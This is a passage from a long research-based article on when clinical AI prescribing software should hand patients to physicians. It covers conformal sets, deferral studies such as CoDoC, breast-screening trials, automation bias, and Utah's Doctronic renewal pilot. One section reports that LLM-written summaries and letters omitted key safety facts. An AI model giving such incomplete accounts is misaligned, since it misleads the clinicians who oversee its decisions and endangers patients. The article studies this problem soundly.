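Of every 1,000 patients, 100 get a set that doesn't include the right drug, which exactly meets the system's 10% target. But 80 of those 100 are among the 200 patients who are off-protocol. The guarantee also applies only to all patients together, so the error rate could be higher than 10% among patients with a single drug in their set, whose cases the software keeps.

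Developers can calibrate the system separately for each group of patients, if they have enough past patients in each group and can tell which group a new patient belongs to. This could work for kidney disease that is already in the record, but not for a disease that nobody has diagnosed.

A set of two or three drugs may still help the physician who receives the case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often.

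### Unfamiliar patients

Another check measures how far a patient is from the patients in the training data, without using the model's confidence. This is easy for a single value. If the oldest patient in the training data was 80, a program can hand anyone older to a physician.

Unusual combinations of ordinary values take more work. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for the fact that some values tend to rise together. For two measurements that are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of r, the distance d is given by

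d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose age and number of medicines have a correlation of 0.8. An older patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.6. A younger patient who is 1.5 standard deviations below average in age but 1.5 above average in medicines has a distance of about 4.7. Neither of the younger patient's values is unusual on its own, but few people that young take so many medicines. A program with a cutoff of 3 would hand the younger patient to a physician and keep the older one.

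Distance from the training data can miss many patients whose treatment has failed, because they resemble patients the model was trained on. A depressed patient who still scores 22 after eight weeks on a drug resembles thousands of others in the records, and so does the woman who halves her blood-pressure tablets to save money. The measure can also flag patients whose unusual features make no difference to treatment. It is therefore best used to supplement the other checks. It is useful because a model's confidence means little for patients unlike any it was trained on.

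### Disagreement between models, and the epilepsy study

A system can also run several models on the same patient and hand the case to a physician when the models' answers differ. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, a study from June 2026, used a version of this method on records from two Ugandan referral centres. One group had 332 patients and 1,040 visits, and the other had 367 patients and 1,509 visits. Nearly all the patients were children. The main tests covered each patient's first three visits.

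At each visit, the system read the clinic notes and earlier prescriptions, then listed three combinations from ten epilepsy drugs in order of preference. It learned from 50 patients in the first group by comparing its suggestions with the physicians' prescriptions and revising its own instructions. The researchers kept five versions of these instructions, all running on the same language model, and used another 20 patients to decide how much weight to give each version.

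The confidence in a combination depends on how many versions suggest it and how high they rank it. A first choice counts for 0.85, a second for 0.11 and a third for 0.04. If the five versions have equal weight, and four list carbamazepine first while the fifth lists it second, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. Confidence can exceed 0.85 only when a version lists the same drugs more than once, because the system then adds the values for each listing.

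The table shows how often the system's top choice exactly matched the physician's drugs at the visits it kept. Doses did not count.

| Visits the system keeps | First group: share kept | First group: agreement | Second group: share kept | Second group: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |
| Most confident quarter | 25% | 96% | 25% | 99% |
| Confidence of at least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
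| Most confident half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Confidence of at least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| All visits | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |

The score separates easier visits from harder ones. If agreement is 90% in the more confident half of the first group and 70% overall, it must be about 50% in the other half. The system learned only from the first group, so the results in the second group show that the score can work at another centre in the same country.

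The researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to report the results, to show the trade-off between accuracy and the number of visits kept. They warn that a clinic would have to set its threshold beforehand and keep checking it as its patients change. They also warn that agreement with a physician does not prove good care. Ugandan physicians prescribe partly according to what is in stock and what families can afford, so a system that copies them also learns those limits. The researchers say the system is not validated for autonomous prescribing and that a clinician should oversee every recommendation.

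A system's output can differ from a physician's decision without being a mistake. Two neurologists found the output of a simpler version of the system acceptable in 104 of 120 reviews, even though the researchers had deliberately picked mostly patients for whom it had not matched the physician's decision.

The 99% figure may also not apply to patients whose treatment has failed. The agreement figures at each level of confidence combine visits where the physician changed the drugs with the more common visits where nothing changed, so high scores could mostly go to children who are doing well.

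Agreement between the five versions also wouldn't reveal a mistake they all make. The neurologists found that the simpler version repeatedly favoured drugs that were hard to get locally, and that it treated every new seizure as a failure of the drug, although an infection might have caused it. If all five versions make that last mistake, their confidence will be high, and a child whose drug appears to have failed will be switched to another. Using models from different companies might help, though in Zhang and colleagues' cancer test, nine different models each missed more than a third of the guideline questions.

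### Learning to defer

So far the threshold rule has assumed that the physician is always right. If the physician's own decision would be wrong with probability q, a handover costs C + q × H, and the rule becomes

p − q > C / H

With a harm of 100 and a cost of 5, a handover is worthwhile only if the software is more than 5 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the physician. For the off-protocol patient, the software's true risk of being wrong is 15%. If the physician would be wrong 4% of the time, the difference is 11 points and the patient should go to the physician. If the physician would be wrong 12% of the time, as in the invented tally at the start, the difference is only 3 points and the handover isn't worthwhile.

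Learning to defer means training a model to make this comparison. The approach dates from a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), it usually differs from a confidence threshold because it explicitly models the human expert's performance. Training requires past cases that record the software's answer, the physician's answer and the correct answer.

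The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as a way to choose between an AI reading of a medical image and a clinician's. As Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, CoDoC receives only the confidence score from an existing AI system, not the image. It has learned from past cases whether the AI or the clinicians were more often right at each score. For example, if the AI was right in 70 of 100 past cases with scores near 0.4 and clinicians were right in 85, CoDoC would pass new cases with that score to a clinician. Because CoDoC doesn't alter the AI system, a hospital could use it with commercial software.

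In British breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. On records from 25,856 women, CoDoC found as many cancers as this process while cutting human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It also reduced callbacks for more tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Google DeepMind reports 25% fewer false positives, but the preprint's table implies a fall of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

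The tuberculosis results show that deferral can't help if the confidence score doesn't identify cases where radiologists do better than the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC improved three of them. For the two most accurate systems, there was almost no improvement even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test data.

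CoDoC also had trouble with hidden subgroups. The breast-screening AI raised many more false alarms than radiologists did in women over 70. CoDoC passed more of these women to a radiologist, although age was not one of its inputs, and this removed much of the excess. But it still did not produce fewer false alarms in this group than radiologists alone. If the exclusion list had included an age rule, a radiologist would have read all of these women's mammograms.

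CoDoC needed local data as well. The AI became less accurate on mammograms from an American community screening centre it had not been trained on. Dvijotham and colleagues retrained the deferral step on cases from that centre. The combination then did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. They report that even 40 local cases were enough for an improvement.

More recent tests of learned deferral have given less clear results. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested it in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, and a model that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better. Adding a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's reading, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with a radiologist involved in 38% of cases.

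One of the best models in that study, however, took only the disease in question as input and reached the same 97.5%. It was in effect a lookup table of who reads which disease best, so a short written list might have worked as well. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because each had read too few of the images.

Learned deferral may not do much better than a plain confidence threshold. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) tested both in *L2D-Clinical*, using 500 sentences from medical case reports. A small specialized model had to detect drug side effects and could pass sentences to a general language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the small model scored 0.911 alone, 0.921 with a fixed threshold and 0.928 with learned deferral. They caution that differences below 0.01, such as the one between the two methods, may be due to chance. The general model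 scored only 0.765 alone, yet passing it 7% of the sentences improved the result. Likewise, a physician could be less accurate than the software overall and still be the right person for some cases.

For treatment decisions, the main obstacle is the lack of a known correct answer to train on. A biopsy eventually shows whether the AI or the radiologist was right about a mammogram, but when a patient's second antidepressant fails, nobody learns whether the drug the software recommended would have worked. Developers can treat the physician's choice as correct, as the epilepsy researchers did, but then the model can't learn when the physician would be wrong.

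### Breast screening after CoDoC

Google DeepMind described CoDoC's settings as "hypothetical" because all the evidence came from old records. Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies. Breast-screening researchers have since run studies with real patients, mostly using simpler rules based on the AI's score.

RSNA's press release describes an intermediate approach, tested in a Dutch study of 41,469 old mammograms. The AI decided alone only when a separate measure of its uncertainty was low enough, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half, which avoids the weakness in the epilepsy study. The AI decided 38% of cases, and the rates of cancer detection and recall barely changed. One cancer that radiologists had found would have been missed because the AI judged the mammogram normal and its uncertainty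 was below the threshold. The first radiologist to read that mammogram had also judged it normal.

A randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden used an AI score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, or cancers that appear between screening rounds. The first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

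A Spanish trial let an AI dismiss low-risk mammograms with no human reading. According to France's Institut national du cancer (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard reading. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

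These trials support letting software handle the clearest cases itself. They provide much less evidence about treatment after a first drug has failed, because most women at screening are healthy, while most patients whose first treatment has failed need a change in their care.

### Missed and needless handovers

Lowering the threshold prevents some missed handovers but adds needless ones. The table shows roughly how many by applying the epilepsy figures to 100 visits in the first Ugandan group, treating each disagreement with the physician as a mistake by the system. The last two columns give the total loss, counting 5 for each handover and either 100 or 20 for each mistake.

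| Visits kept | Missed handovers | Needless handovers | Total cost, harm 100 | Total cost, harm 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 750 | 350 |
| 25 | 1 | 46 | 475 | 395 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 500 | 500 |

If a mistake causes 100 units of harm, the system should handle only about a quarter of visits itself, and the total is then just 5% lower than if a physician saw everyone. If a mistake causes 20 units, handling half is the best of these options. So the system could be quite useful for minor decisions but nearly useless for dangerous ones. The calculation is rough because it assumes that physicians are always right after a handover.

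Needless handovers may also put patients at risk, which the table doesn't show. Physicians who receive 46 routine cases for every 29 that need a physician may start to skim, and then miss a patient who needed their attention.

A clinic can count its needless handovers but not all its missed ones. A physician sees every case that the software hands over and can judge whether it needed a physician. Nobody reviews the cases that the software keeps, so the clinic learns of a missed handover only if the patient complains, gets worse or goes to hospital. A patient who stays on a failing antidepressant may do none of these. If the clinic adjusts its handover threshold based on the errors it can see, it will tend to hand over fewer and fewer patients.

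Breast screening studies have addressed this problem. In the Spanish study, radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way, including those the AI dismissed. The Swedish trial counted interval cancers, and CoDoC's British records included 39 months of follow-up. Anyone running a prescribing system would have to collect similar evidence, most simply by having physicians review a random sample of the cases the system keeps. The sample has to be random because reviewing only the cases with the least confident estimates would miss patients like the one with an estimated risk of 3% and a true risk of 15%.

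The sample also has to be fairly large. If the software should have handed over 2% of the cases it kept, a review of 50 kept cases has a 36% chance of finding none of these mistakes. A review of 150 that finds none puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 2%. If one kept patient in ten is off-protocol, finding 150 of them takes about 1,500 reviews. Handover figures from Utah's prescribing pilots are hard to interpret without such a review, because they don't show how many of the kept cases were mistakes. The reviewing physicians should decide each case before seeing the software's decision, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to approve its mistakes.

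## What the physician adds after a handover, and where this fails

Handing a case over helps the patient only if the physician then does something useful. People who consider a physician necessary at this point argue that physicians can get information the system lacks, that they reason better when no protocol applies, that they can weigh a patient's goals when there is too little evidence to guide treatment, and that patients and courts can hold them responsible. Better software or different rules would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

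### Information, reasoning, goals and responsibility

Information is the strongest of the four. *Investigation and management of resistant hypertension*, a position statement from the British and Irish Hypertension Society, lists what a specialist adds when a patient's blood pressure stays high after the usual checks: a more detailed search for secondary causes, a urine test or supervised dosing to check that the patient takes their tablets, and a treatment plan. The society's *Adult hypertension referral pathway and therapeutic management* reserves referral for patients in whom further investigation is likely to change what happens next.

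Software can order a blood test but can't examine the patient. A patient may tell a doctor in private that he stopped a drug because it made him impotent, which he might not type into a form, though patients aren't always candid with doctors either. Much of this work doesn't need a physician. A nurse, for example, can watch patients take their tablets. The need for this information is therefore a clearer reason to see patients in person than to have a physician see them.

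The claim about reasoning has much weaker support. In the comparisons described earlier, physicians rarely did better than language models on management plans. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes randomized trials in which physicians who used a model did not reliably outperform the model alone. If physicians could tell where the model was wrong, they should have done better with it than it did alone. Software also sometimes catches what specialists miss. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a study of 17 patients, a model pointed out a finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the specialists changed their recommendation. As software improves, this reason for handing patients over to a physician could disappear.

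A patient's goals matter most when the evidence can't settle the choice. One example is renal denervation, a procedure that damages nerves around the kidney arteries to lower blood pressure. According to the British and Irish statement, early unblinded trials showed large falls in pressure, but the first randomized trial did not reproduce them, and the UK then had a decade-long moratorium on the procedure. Researchers have since designed better trials. A patient who hates taking tablets may reasonably want the procedure, while another with the same readings may not.

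Software can collect patients' preferences, as PETRUSHKA does for side effects. Patients who don't yet know what they want probably need to talk it through with someone, but that could be a nurse, and a hurried physician may assume what they want without asking.

A physician also adds responsibility, which doesn't depend on making better decisions. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, two hospital physicians disagree about the value of computer alerts. Brodkin defends the alerts but insists that responsibility must stay with humans. Patel argues that supervising a system is fundamentally different from owning a clinical decision. Patel's distinction is a problem for any clinic that relies on a physician's signature, because a physician with two minutes per case can take the blame for a decision without having had a real chance to change it. Lawmakers could also place responsibility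 on the clinic or the developer, so this reason for involving a physician depends on rules as much as on medicine.

### One patient after the handover

Suppose a 58-year-old man's blood pressure is still 158/94 after he has reached the last step of the Resolve to Save Lives protocol. He takes amlodipine, losartan and hydrochlorothiazide. The software hands him over to a physician, who receives his readings, doses and refill dates, with a summary containing the entries "takes tablets as prescribed" and "no secondary cause recorded". The first entry comes from the patient's own answers, and the second may only mean that nobody has looked for a secondary cause.

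*The Role of Renal Denervation in the Treatment of Hypertension in Canada*, a discussion from the Canadian Hypertension Specialists Society, recommends a structured work-up for such patients. The table shows invented results for the man from a work-up of this kind.

| Step | Result | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the blood pressure | Home readings average 149/91, above the 135/85 threshold | The patient and software |
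| Check the tablets | Refills are regular, and a urine test finds all three drugs | Software and a laboratory |
| Ask about other substances | He takes ibuprofen for his knee; without it he averages 145/89 | Software, a nurse or a pharmacist |
| Improve the combination | Indapamide replaces hydrochlorothiazide, and he averages 142/88 | A pharmacist, nurse practitioner or family physician |
| Reopen the diagnosis | High aldosterone and low renin suggest primary aldosteronism | Software could order the test; a physician interprets it |
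| Find the source | Blood from the veins of both adrenal glands shows that one makes most of the hormone | A specialist centre |
| Choose the treatment | Surgery to remove the gland, or long-term spironolactone | The patient and a specialist |

The first four steps don't require a specialist. *Identifying pseudo-resistant hypertension and optimizing diuretic therapy for confirmed resistant cases*, a Canadian study, recommends that a family physician, pharmacist or nurse practitioner check the blood pressure measurement and the diuretic before referring a patient. The last three steps are harder without a specialist. *Characterizing Hypertension Specialist Care in Canada*, a national survey, found that most hypertension centres had access to adrenal vein sampling, formal sleep studies and renal denervation, which few family practices could offer.

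A fourth drug might have lowered this man's blood pressure and hidden his adrenal disease. He would also have kept taking a daily painkiller that can damage the kidneys when combined with losartan and a diuretic.

### When the summary leaves out the decisive fact

Suppose the man had told the software's chatbot about the ibuprofen, but the summary didn't mention it. A physician who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect an omission like this, whereas they could at least check a false statement against the record.

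There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in handovers. The closest study, *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, examined 29 letters written by ChatGPT-5, each arguing that a kidney patient's drug should be covered. Only one letter contained a false statement, and reviewers rated the clinical reasoning as strong in 26, but the recurring errors included leaving out key safety considerations. A letter like this is meant to persuade, so a handover summary might be less one-sided. The pattern is still worrying, because omissions are hard to notice in a letter that is fluent and almost entirely accurate.

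Errors can also pass from the record into the summary. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test in which 20 language models accepted mistakes more often in realistic discharge notes, which a handover system would read, than in social media conversations.

One protection is a fixed form on which the system must write "not asked" or "not tested" beside each item of the work-up it skipped. In this case, "other medicines: not asked" would have prompted the physician to ask.

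### Whether specialist review improves outcomes

A full work-up often changes the diagnosis. The review *Medical Measures in Hypertensives Considered Resistant* states that surprisingly few patients still have true resistance once clinicians have dealt with missed doses and secondary causes. This finding does not establish whether patients then live longer or have fewer strokes.

*Association between care by hypertension specialists and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,680 patients admitted to a hospital in Urumqi, China, with uncontrolled blood pressure, for a median of four years. About half had at least one stay at the hospital's hypertension centre. The others saw cardiologists, kidney specialists, general physicians and other internists. The figures in the last column are adjusted for recorded differences between the groups.

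| Events per 1,000 patients a year | Hypertension centre | Other departments | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major cardiovascular event | 21.5 | 39.7 | 0.67 (0.57 to 0.79) |
| Non-fatal stroke | 12.2 | 24.0 | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.79) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 3.1 | 7.0 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.69) |
| Cardiovascular death | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.31 (0.74 to 2.32) |

A reduction of a third in major events would be large for a change of clinic, but the groups were very different at the start. Patients at the centre were almost six years younger on average, and 21% had diabetes, compared with 46% elsewhere. After adjustment, the difference in cardiovascular deaths disappeared and even reversed, although there were too few deaths to say much. By the E-value formula used earlier for vasopressin, a hidden factor would need to be associated with both specialist care and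 cardiovascular events by a ratio of about 2.3 each to explain the whole association, which makes this result harder to dismiss than the vasopressin one.

The grouping may also have favoured the centre. Cai and colleagues counted anyone who reached it during the five years as a specialist patient. A patient who first went to another department would therefore count against the other departments if they died before a transfer, but would be counted as the centre's patient if they survived to transfer.

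Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that a physician's judgment is necessary, because everyone in the study had physicians. By its own description, the centre differed in its systematic, guideline-based management, especially its search for secondary causes. Software could prompt any department to begin that search. Also, more than a third of the patients were taking no blood-pressure drugs at the start, so no treatment had failed for them yet.

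### How physicians respond to wrong advice

When the software hands a patient over to a physician, it usually includes its assessment. That assessment is more likely to be wrong for off-protocol patients, and the physician may accept it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The investigators gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, they inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% chose to consult the model.

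Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the second group's scores on those three cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

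Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong automated suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

However, when a physician agrees with a machine's wrong answer, the machine may not have caused the mistake. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without help. The other 12, or 0.2% of all readings, had gone from right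 to wrong. Pathologists were right without help in at most about 39 of the 120, so they gave up at least three in ten of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted.

Citations can make the problem worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered, saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers cases in which the physician and the model could not both be right.

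| | Physician thought a source supported the model | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The 35% is imprecise because the bottom row has only 48 decisions and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. It still gives reason to doubt that sources alone will let physicians catch a system's mistakes. Recording an answer first, which is often suggested to reduce automation bias, didn't prevent these reversals either.

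Overall, physicians who were wrong switched to correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right dropped their answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong. If System A and the physicians in the invented tally make their mistakes independently, applying these rates to them gives a rough idea of how the advice affects different patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | On protocol | Off protocol |
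|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right | 40 | 96 |
| Mistakes the advice corrects | 25 | 62 |
| Physician right, software wrong | 10 | 176 |
| Mistakes the advice causes | 3 | 62 |

The advice prevents about eight times as many mistakes as it causes for on-protocol patients, but makes no net difference for off-protocol patients. A trial that mixed the two groups would show a benefit, and the clinic could then give physicians advice that has no net benefit for the patients the clinic hands over.

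Software design can reduce this bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Other models probably notice errors inserted by researchers more easily than errors they would make themselves, so the traffic light may help less with unusual patients.

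Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for a specialist. When the researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes who had received the chatbot's report, they did hardly better than chance. This suggests that the physicians were not copying its assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

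Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was similar when they had to hurry, but their estimates were further from the truth.

### Learning that a treatment does nothing

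Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, but when a treatment is failing, the physician has to notice that a drug isn't working even though the software predicted it would. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested something close to this in two online experiments (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026).

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

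| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug that works: rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians gave the useless drug to so many patients that they had little chance to see how people fared without it. An average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, which looks like success. The only evidence that people recovered just as often without the drug came from the roughly seven patients left untreated.

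The label accounts for the gap of roughly 20 points between the two groups, but not for the whole overestimate, since physicians also gave the useless drug 47 points in patients the AI had written off. People commonly credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues add that deferring to the label might have been sensible, because the physicians didn't know the disease and hadn't been told whether the AI had been validated.

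This counts against physicians as well as against the software. A physician who judges a second-line drug from memory is in much the same position as the people in this experiment, whereas a program can compare recovery rates in treated and untreated patients.

### Loss of skill

Physicians who work with software for years may also become less able to work without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

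Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and Budzyń and colleagues list many limitations. The most serious is that the number of examinations nearly doubled in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or because these patients had fewer. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

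Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of practice to lose a skill. If the effect is real, it seems more likely that doctors pay less attention on days without AI, and attention should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

Nobody in this study chose treatments, so it is only indirectly relevant to handovers. A physician who sees only the cases that software hands over would get more practice with difficult patients but would rarely see an ordinary response to a first drug, which could make unusual responses harder to recognize.

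### Too few physicians

All of this assumes that a physician is available. Atman Health, which sells an alternative to cardiologist visits, cites a 2024 analysis in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* which found that 46% of US counties (1,454 of 3,143) have no practising cardiologist. The share of patients affected is probably smaller, because counties differ greatly in population, and many of these counties have family physicians. But the shortage is real, and it extends beyond the United States. The Canadian study of apparent resistance cites median waits of 52 to 109 days between a family doctor's referral and an appointment in internal medicine, cardiology or kidney medicine. A program that reviews patients every four weeks would review each patient about two to four times during that wait.

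An automated programme could make the queue longer. If it treats 100,000 people for high blood pressure and hands over the 5% who may have resistant hypertension, physicians will receive 5,000 people, twice as many as the busiest centre in the Canadian survey sees in a year. Even a small shortfall in capacity can create a long wait. If software hands over 60 patients a week and physicians can see 50, then after a year 520 people are waiting, and a new patient will wait more than ten weeks. If ten of the 60 weekly handovers were needless, they would account for the entire delay.

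Developers conclude that the alternative to their software is often no physician. Suppose a patient's chance of serious harm over the next three months is 2% if a physician takes over now, 4% if the software chooses the next treatment, and 6% if nothing changes. The physician is the best choice, but if the earliest appointment is three months away, refusing to let the software act because a physician would do better would leave the patient with a 6% risk instead of 4%.

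A shortage of cardiologists doesn't make an unsafe decision safe. If the software's risk were 8% instead of 4%, waiting for a cardiologist would be better, however few there were. Atman Health's chief medical officer, Rahul Deo, says that a single wrong adjustment in heart failure can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an arrhythmia. Someone who lives far from a hospital is more likely to reach it too late, so the same mistake can do more harm in counties with few cardiologists, where the case for automation seems strongest.

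The scarcity argument therefore depends on an accurate estimate of harm to off-protocol patients, which few developers have. The choice is also wider than a specialist or a machine, because a family physician, a pharmacist or a cardiologist on a video call could take many of these cases. The British and Irish society's referral guidance includes advice on treating patients while they wait for a specialist. For the remaining cases, an automated system could have a similar plan, with repeat blood tests, treatment changes that are easy to reverse, and a deadline for a person to see the patient.

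## Automated prescribing in Utah and in the federal heart programme

Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions but may not change them. The software comes from Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. When a patient's first drug fails, a physician has to choose the second treatment, but the software still has to detect the failure, or it will renew a drug that isn't working. ADVOCATE, the federal heart programme, aims to let software change the treatment itself.

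### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It allows the software to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 common drugs, including many for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug. The agreement excludes controlled substances, and the software may not start a drug or change a treatment plan.

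| Step | What the software does | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirms who the patient is through an outside service | Gives the patient a technical-support email address |
| Current prescription | Reads the name, drug and dose from a photo of the label or bottle | Gives the patient the same email address |
| Pharmacy records | Searches Surescripts, a prescription network, for a newer prescription | Hands the case to a clinician licensed in Utah |
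| Medical questions | Asks about the condition, whether the drug works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests | Hands the case to a physician if a trigger applies |
| Decision | Compares the answers with clinical guidelines | Sends the renewal to a pharmacy, or the case to a physician |

Under Part 3B of the agreement, a pharmacist with concerns can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. The software must hand over a case when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Another part of the agreement requires it to hand over cases that fall outside guidelines or raise safety concerns.

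These triggers are hard to audit because the agreement gives no values for the thresholds. It doesn't list a drug that has stopped working as a trigger, though such a case would presumably fall outside guidelines. It also doesn't specify how the software should find out whether a drug works, and it doesn't require a blood pressure reading for patients with hypertension.

The 58-year-old man described earlier had a blood pressure of 158/94 on amlodipine, losartan and hydrochlorothiazide, which are all on Doctronic's list. If he used the software and reported that reading, it should hand him over to a clinician, because it can't change his treatment. But high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and a man without a home monitor may sincerely answer that his tablets are working. His pharmacy records would show regular refills, and the software could renew all three drugs for another 90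 days. Ibuprofen is also on the list, so he could ask the software to renew the painkiller that is raising his blood pressure, although the check for drug interactions should catch that.

### How many cases physicians review

Reports differ on how many cases physicians check before the software can act alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) puts it at the first 250 patients.

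The agreement supports Mello's version. It requires advance review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and sets no separate count for each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a count of 250 per class would mean at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. The state can amend the agreement in writing, but its later letter to the medical board describes the review phases without mentioning drug classes.

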